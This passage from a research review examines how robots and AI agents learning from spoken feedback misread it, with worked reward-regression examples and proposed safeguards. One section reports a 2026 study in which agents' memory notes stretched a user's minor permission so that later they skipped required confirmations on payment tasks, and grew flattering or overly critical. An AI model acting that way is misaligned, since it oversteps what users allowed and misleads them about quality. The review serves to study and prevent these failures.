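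If one trip in 20 is like the second scene, where the distances diverge, the first learner loses 0.35 units per trip on average. Someone who watches ten trips has a 60% chance of seeing no mistake. The correct remark about the laptop fixes the robot's behaviour in the second scene, and the user may take this as proof that the robot has understood. But the robot still passes too close to the laptop in the third scene.

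Reducing the table weight is not enough to correct the robot's behaviour. In the second scene, the robot chooses A only if the laptop weight is more than about 0.86 times the table weight. After nine neutral remarks about the table, the laptop weight is 0 and the table weight is 1.00, so the robot still chooses B.

### Feedback on the behaviour that follows

A user who sees the robot take route B can comment on it, which gives the learner a chance to detect the error. In the regression model, though, accurate feedback can make the error worse at first.

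Suppose the user gives route B faint praise. The learner scales the route's features to f = (0.18, 0.82), and the sentiment that matches the true weights is 1.82, but the learner predicted 8.02. Lowering either weight would reduce the gap. The table weight already has a low variance (0.49), while the laptop weight is still almost unconstrained (variance 25), so the update changes the laptop weight much more. The laptop weight falls from 0 to −17.0 and the table weight from 9.80 to 8.30. After one misread remark and one accurate one, the learned reward favours routes that pass close to the laptop.

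If the user then says that distance from the laptop is good, and the learner grounds this correctly, the weights become (8.96, 6.01). This time the remark about the laptop also lowers the table weight, because the comment on route B had made the two weights negatively correlated. The robot now chooses correctly in the second scene but still takes the wrong route in the third, by a narrow margin.

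*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions under which such errors eventually stop mattering. The learner never sees its reward. It considers many hypotheses about what the task is, discards those that conflict with the feedback, and uses the rest to pick actions. Its total regret after T steps grows no faster than about T^¾, so its average regret per step shrinks towards zero. Language can also make learning much faster. When the task is to find a hidden sequence of steps, the difficulty of learning grows exponentially with the sequence's length if the feedback is only "right" or "wrong", but only in proportion to the length if the feedback corrects the first mistake.

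The guarantee assumes that the true hypothesis is among those the learner considers, that the learner can interpret the feedback, and that the feedback is unbiased, meaning that on average no other hypothesis fits it better than the true one. Xu and colleagues allow for small errors, but misgrounding can easily break this last condition. If the learner attributes 15% of the remarks about the laptop to the table, the weights that best fit its record are (10, 10), not (10, 0), so more remarks of the same kind make it more certain of the wrong answer. In the earlier example, the learner loses 7 on one trip in 20, so total regret keeps growing by an average of 0.35 per trip. A missing feature breaks the first assumption, because no setting of the weights is then correct.

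### Lowering the weights of unmentioned features

After each ordinary update, the second learner of Sumers and colleagues makes another that assigns a sentiment of −30 to the features the remark didn't mention. This lowers the weights of those features, so it can gradually reduce a wrong weight even if no remark mentions the wrong feature.

When the grounding is right, every remark about the laptop now also lowers the table weight, so the 9.80 from the earlier mistake no longer lasts indefinitely.

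When the grounding is wrong, the rule penalises the feature the speaker meant. If the learner takes "that" to be the table, it treats the laptop as unmentioned, so the table weight rises and the laptop weight falls below 0. A remark meant to keep the robot away from the laptop then teaches it to move towards the laptop. Even when a remark is grounded correctly, the rule can lower the weight on something else the user cares about, because users who care about two things rarely mention both at once. For example, "Keep the mug level" would lower the weight on distance from the laptop, even if the user also wanted the robot to stay away from it.

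In the live test with 148 new teachers, the learner with both extra rules scored 42.8% and the simple learner scored 34.7%. Sumers and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate the difference at 7.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 2.7 to 12.9. When they replayed messages from the earlier human pairs, the scores were 38.2% and 30.6%, a similar gap.

This is good evidence that the two rules help together. But they weren't tested separately, so the rule that treats neutral remarks as praise could account for the whole gain, and the penalty on unmentioned features could even have reduced it. The game also made the penalty easier to apply correctly, because teachers mostly used predictable names for three colours and three shapes. A learner that often misinterprets what "that" refers to would penalise the intended feature far more often.

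Scores also rose faster over the ten levels with live teachers than with replayed messages. Sumers and colleagues suggest that live teachers helped by adapting their feedback to what the learner had just done. Some of this feedback may have corrected earlier misunderstandings, although we can't tell from the scores which errors the teachers fixed.

### Hard and soft masks

A learner that uses relevance masks can limit the harm from a wrong mask by not trusting it completely. In *Masked IRL*, Hwang and colleagues compare two ways of applying the same mask. Hard masking sets every component of the state that the mask marks as irrelevant to zero before the reward network sees it. Soft masking is the training penalty described earlier, which leaves the components in place:

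total loss = loss on the demonstrations + λ Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ) |r(s with component j disturbed) − r(s)|

Here mⱼ is the mask's entry for component j, r(s) is the reward for state s, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Hwang and colleagues disturb a component by adding a random number between 0 and 1 to it.

With a linear reward, disturbing component j changes the reward by the size of its weight times the random number, so the average penalty is λ|wⱼ|/2. Suppose the demonstrations alone would put a weight at 10, with a loss of (w − 10)²/2, and the mask wrongly marks that component as irrelevant. With λ = 4, the total loss is (w − 10)²/2 + 2|w|, which is smallest at w = 8, so soft masking reduces the weight by a fifth. Hard masking removes the weight's effect entirely, and more demonstrations can't restore it because the network never receives the component. If the demonstrations alone would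 have put the weight at only 1, perhaps because of a chance correlation, the same soft penalty would have reduced it to 0. Soft masking can thus remove weak, accidental patterns while mostly preserving weights that the demonstrations strongly support.

Neither method protects against a mask that wrongly marks a component as relevant. The network can then rely on that component, as it could without a mask.

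Hwang and colleagues tested hard and soft masking on the simulated coffee task. The simulated user's preferences covered five features: distances from the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face, and the angle of the mug. The user could want each feature high, want it low or not care, which gives 242 possible preferences. The researchers trained on 40 of these and fine-tuned on 30 others. With oracle masks, both methods ranked movements better than a learner that received the instruction but no mask. With masks inferred by GPT-4o, soft masking still did better than no mask, but hard masking did poorly, especially as the number of demonstrations grew. Hwang and colleagues suggest that hard masking did poorly because it deleted components that mattered.

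The next experiment used 1,200 demonstrations in which two experts guided a physical robot arm by hand to show 50 different preferences. For each test preference, regret was the difference in true reward between the best movement in a fixed set of recordings and the one the learned reward scored highest. Compared with the learner that received only the instruction, soft masking reduced regret by 59.4% with oracle masks and by 44.8% with inferred ones. Inferred masks therefore gave about three quarters of the reduction achieved with oracle masks, and left about 36% more regret.

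This comparison nearly measures the harm done by wrong features, because the two versions differed only in their masks. The figure is an average, though, so it could reflect a few badly wrong masks or many slightly wrong ones. The arm also chooses from recorded movements, which limits the damage because it can't do anything the experts never demonstrated. A robot that plans freely with a wrong reward could do much worse, like the one in the study by Tien and colleagues that moved a spoon past the patient's mouth.

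Hwang and colleagues also measured how much the learned reward varied when they added random noise to components that the true preference did not involve. Soft masking gave much lower variance than hard masking or no mask. An auditor can run the same test on any learned reward, one component at a time, to find which irrelevant components it depends on.

### Feedback that spreads to other situations

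Even a correctly grounded remark can change behaviour in situations the speaker didn't mean, as with the table whose wet paint had since dried. A reward weight can't record the conditions under which a remark applies. Language-model assistants that keep written notes between sessions could record those conditions with the request, but research from 2026 suggests that they often leave them out.

In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) had AI agents carry out 20 minor coding chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When the agent first asked for confirmation, a scripted user replied with a phrase such as "you don't need to keep asking me." The agent then finished the chore and wrote a note for future sessions. Agents running on five models wrote 599 notes, of which 93.0% were rated on a five-level scale as broader than what the user had said. For example,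 "Go ahead, no need to check with me" became a rule against ever asking for confirmation.

In later sessions, the same models were given simulated high-stakes tasks, such as payments. Without notes, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 acted without a required check in fewer than 1% of cases. With notes, the rate rose to 66–81% for Sonnet and 35–58% for Opus.

Better notes would solve only part of the problem. When Liang and colleagues gave the two models the original conversation instead of a note, the rate was lower but still between 10% and 60%. The conversation made clear that the user was talking about a minor chore, but the models still applied the permission more widely. A note's breadth also didn't consistently predict how often an agent would act unsafely, so an auditor can't judge the risk from the notes alone.

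Two of the experiments resemble misgrounding more closely. In one, users asked the agent to prioritise speed on the current chore. Only 32 of the 575 resulting notes tied the request to that chore, and most turned speed into a lasting goal. In the other, users described a painful event and asked for kindness, which is a request about tone. In later sessions, the agents' notes changed how they judged quality as well as their tone. Sonnet 4.6 missed 29% of the errors in users' mathematics, up from 22%, and preferred the user's weaker poem 55% of the time, up from 21%. When users had instead complained about careless feedback, Opus 4.7 became too critical and found flaws in 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%.

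Liang and colleagues designed the later tasks to fall outside the original request, so these rates show how badly agents can fail, not how often they fail in ordinary use. Most of the models also came from one company.

Similar errors occur when the stored preference is accurate. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models stored preferences, such as a humorous tone, then asked them to write formal messages, for example to a tax official. GPT-5.2 applied 87% of the preferences that suited the message but also 41% of those that didn't. For Gemini 3 Pro, the figures were 89% and 86%, so suitability made little difference. Instructing the models to use only suitable preferences cut the rate for unsuitable ones to 22% for GPT-5.2 and 13% for Gemini, and only slightly lowered the rate for suitable ones. Turning on step-by-step reasoning made two other models apply more of both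 kinds.

*How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) found that more capable base models were worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences when they chose between given answers. In one example, a user asked for a gift for a cat, and stored preferences for words such as "lively" and "reunion" pushed the answer towards a party.

These studies all assume that the assistant should keep the preference and use it selectively. *PersistBench* (2026) calls it cross-domain leakage when a memory from one area of life wrongly affects an answer in another. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) adds two failures that matter for a household robot: an assistant can let an old preference influence its answer after recognising a newer one, and it can apply one person's valid preference to somebody else. If two people share the coffee robot, "stay away from the laptop" may be right for one person's desk and wrong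 for the other's.

Training can reduce the effect of feedback on cases where it doesn't apply. In *RLVF*, putting the feedback in the prompt scored 0.68 for following it where it applied and 0.50 for changing the model's behaviour where it didn't, with 0 meaning no change. The paper's training method scored 0.56 and 0.15. It used prompts where the feedback applied, unrelated prompts, and prompts that only looked related. For a request to answer specific Python questions with code alone, "Is Python or Julia more popular for NLP?" looks related but needs an ordinary answer. An auditor of a reward learner can also test scenes that only look related to the feedback. For the laptop remark, a scene with a closed laptop case on the table is a harder test than an empty room.

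### Showing the user the change

The simplest safeguard is to tell the user what the learner has inferred before it becomes permanent. Unlike "Got it", a message such as "From now on I'll keep farther from the table" tells the user the feature, the direction and the duration, so the user can correct any of them.

A weight means little to most people, so the robot should also show how its behaviour will change. It could display the old and new routes in a scene where the laptop and the table call for different routes.

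A user may confirm the wrong feature, since people sometimes accept an answer that isn't theirs, as they did in Wu's experiment with swapped choices. If the robot offers a short list ("the laptop, the table or neither?") and a choice between "this time" and "always", the user has to choose instead of just agreeing. To keep the burden low, the robot can ask only about changes that would alter its behaviour.

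The robot should respond to urgent feedback without waiting for confirmation. If the user shouts "Stay away!", it should stop or back off at once, then ask whether to change its permanent weights.

### Keeping a record that allows reversal

An opposite remark does not fully reverse a change. A complaint about distance from the table with ζ = −10 would bring the table weight from 9.80 down to 0, but would also reduce its variance to 0.25. The learner would then be confident that the table doesn't matter, even though it has received no accurate information about the table.

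Restoring an old copy of the weights removes the error but also discards everything learned since the copy was saved. A better method is to store the target vector f and sentiment ζ of every remark. In the regression model, each remark adds ff′/σ² to the inverse of the covariance matrix (f′ is f written as a row) and fζ/σ² to a running total. Multiplying the covariance matrix by that total gives the weights. To undo one remark, the learner subtracts that remark's two contributions and keeps those of the other remarks.

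The learner at (8.96, 6.01) had received the misgrounded remark, the faint praise for route B and a correct remark about the laptop. If the user later explains that "that" meant the laptop, the learner can subtract the misgrounded remark and add it again with f = (1, 0), which changes the weights to (9.90, 0.02). The faint praise that had pushed the laptop weight to −17.0 now does no harm, because it was accurate all along.

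Other designs need different records. QuickLAP adds a step to each weight, so the builder can store that step and subtract it later. The builder should also check later updates, because the language model was given the wrong weights when it interpreted later remarks, and the driver was reacting to behaviour that those weights had caused. With a neural network, the builder can't subtract the effect of a single remark and has to retrain the network without the bad remark or with the corrected one. This requires the system to have kept the remarks, their contexts and the masks.

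Users also need a way to request the reversal. *MindMemOS* (2026) describes a memory system for AI agents in which people revise stored memories in plain language. The system doesn't store feedback that applies only to the current task, but it can use that feedback to correct or delete a one-off detail it had wrongly stored as permanent. Telling the coffee robot "That was only because of the wet paint" could likewise remove the lasting change to the table weight.

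### Testing before saving

*TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tests what it has learned from a correction before applying it. The system turns the correction into a written rule with a scope, conditions and exceptions. If the meaning remains ambiguous, the system keeps the rule inactive and never shows it to the agent. For a clear rule, it may also prepare an automatic check. A language model writes examples that follow the rule, break it or fall outside it, and a separate model call labels them without access to the intended answers. The system uses the check only if these labels match the intended answers and the check gives the right result on every example.

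Zhou and colleagues let agents learn from three simulated users, then gave them new tasks without further corrections. On one set of tasks, agents powered by GPT-5.6 Sol violated a user preference in 39% of rounds with TellOnce, compared with 82% for the best competing memory system. Agents given the same relevant rules as text, but no checks, violated a preference in 56% of rounds, so the checks helped beyond reminding agents of the rules. The score mainly measures whether agents follow rules that apply, so it provides little evidence about whether they apply rules too broadly.

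A reward learner can use the same procedure with scenes instead of written examples. Before saving a change to its weights, it plans in a set of scenes with both the old and the new weights and lists the choices that differ. After "Stay away from the laptop", its route should change where the laptop is in the way and stay the same where only the table is. If the learner had changed the table weight by mistake, its route would also change in the scenes with only the table.

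The expected answers should come from the user's confirmed meaning or from someone who hasn't seen the learner's interpretation. Otherwise a wrong update could pass every test. The test set should also include scenes from earlier confirmed remarks, so that an update can't undo an old preference unnoticed. When the new weights fail, the learner can keep the old ones, store the remark as unresolved and ask the user about it.
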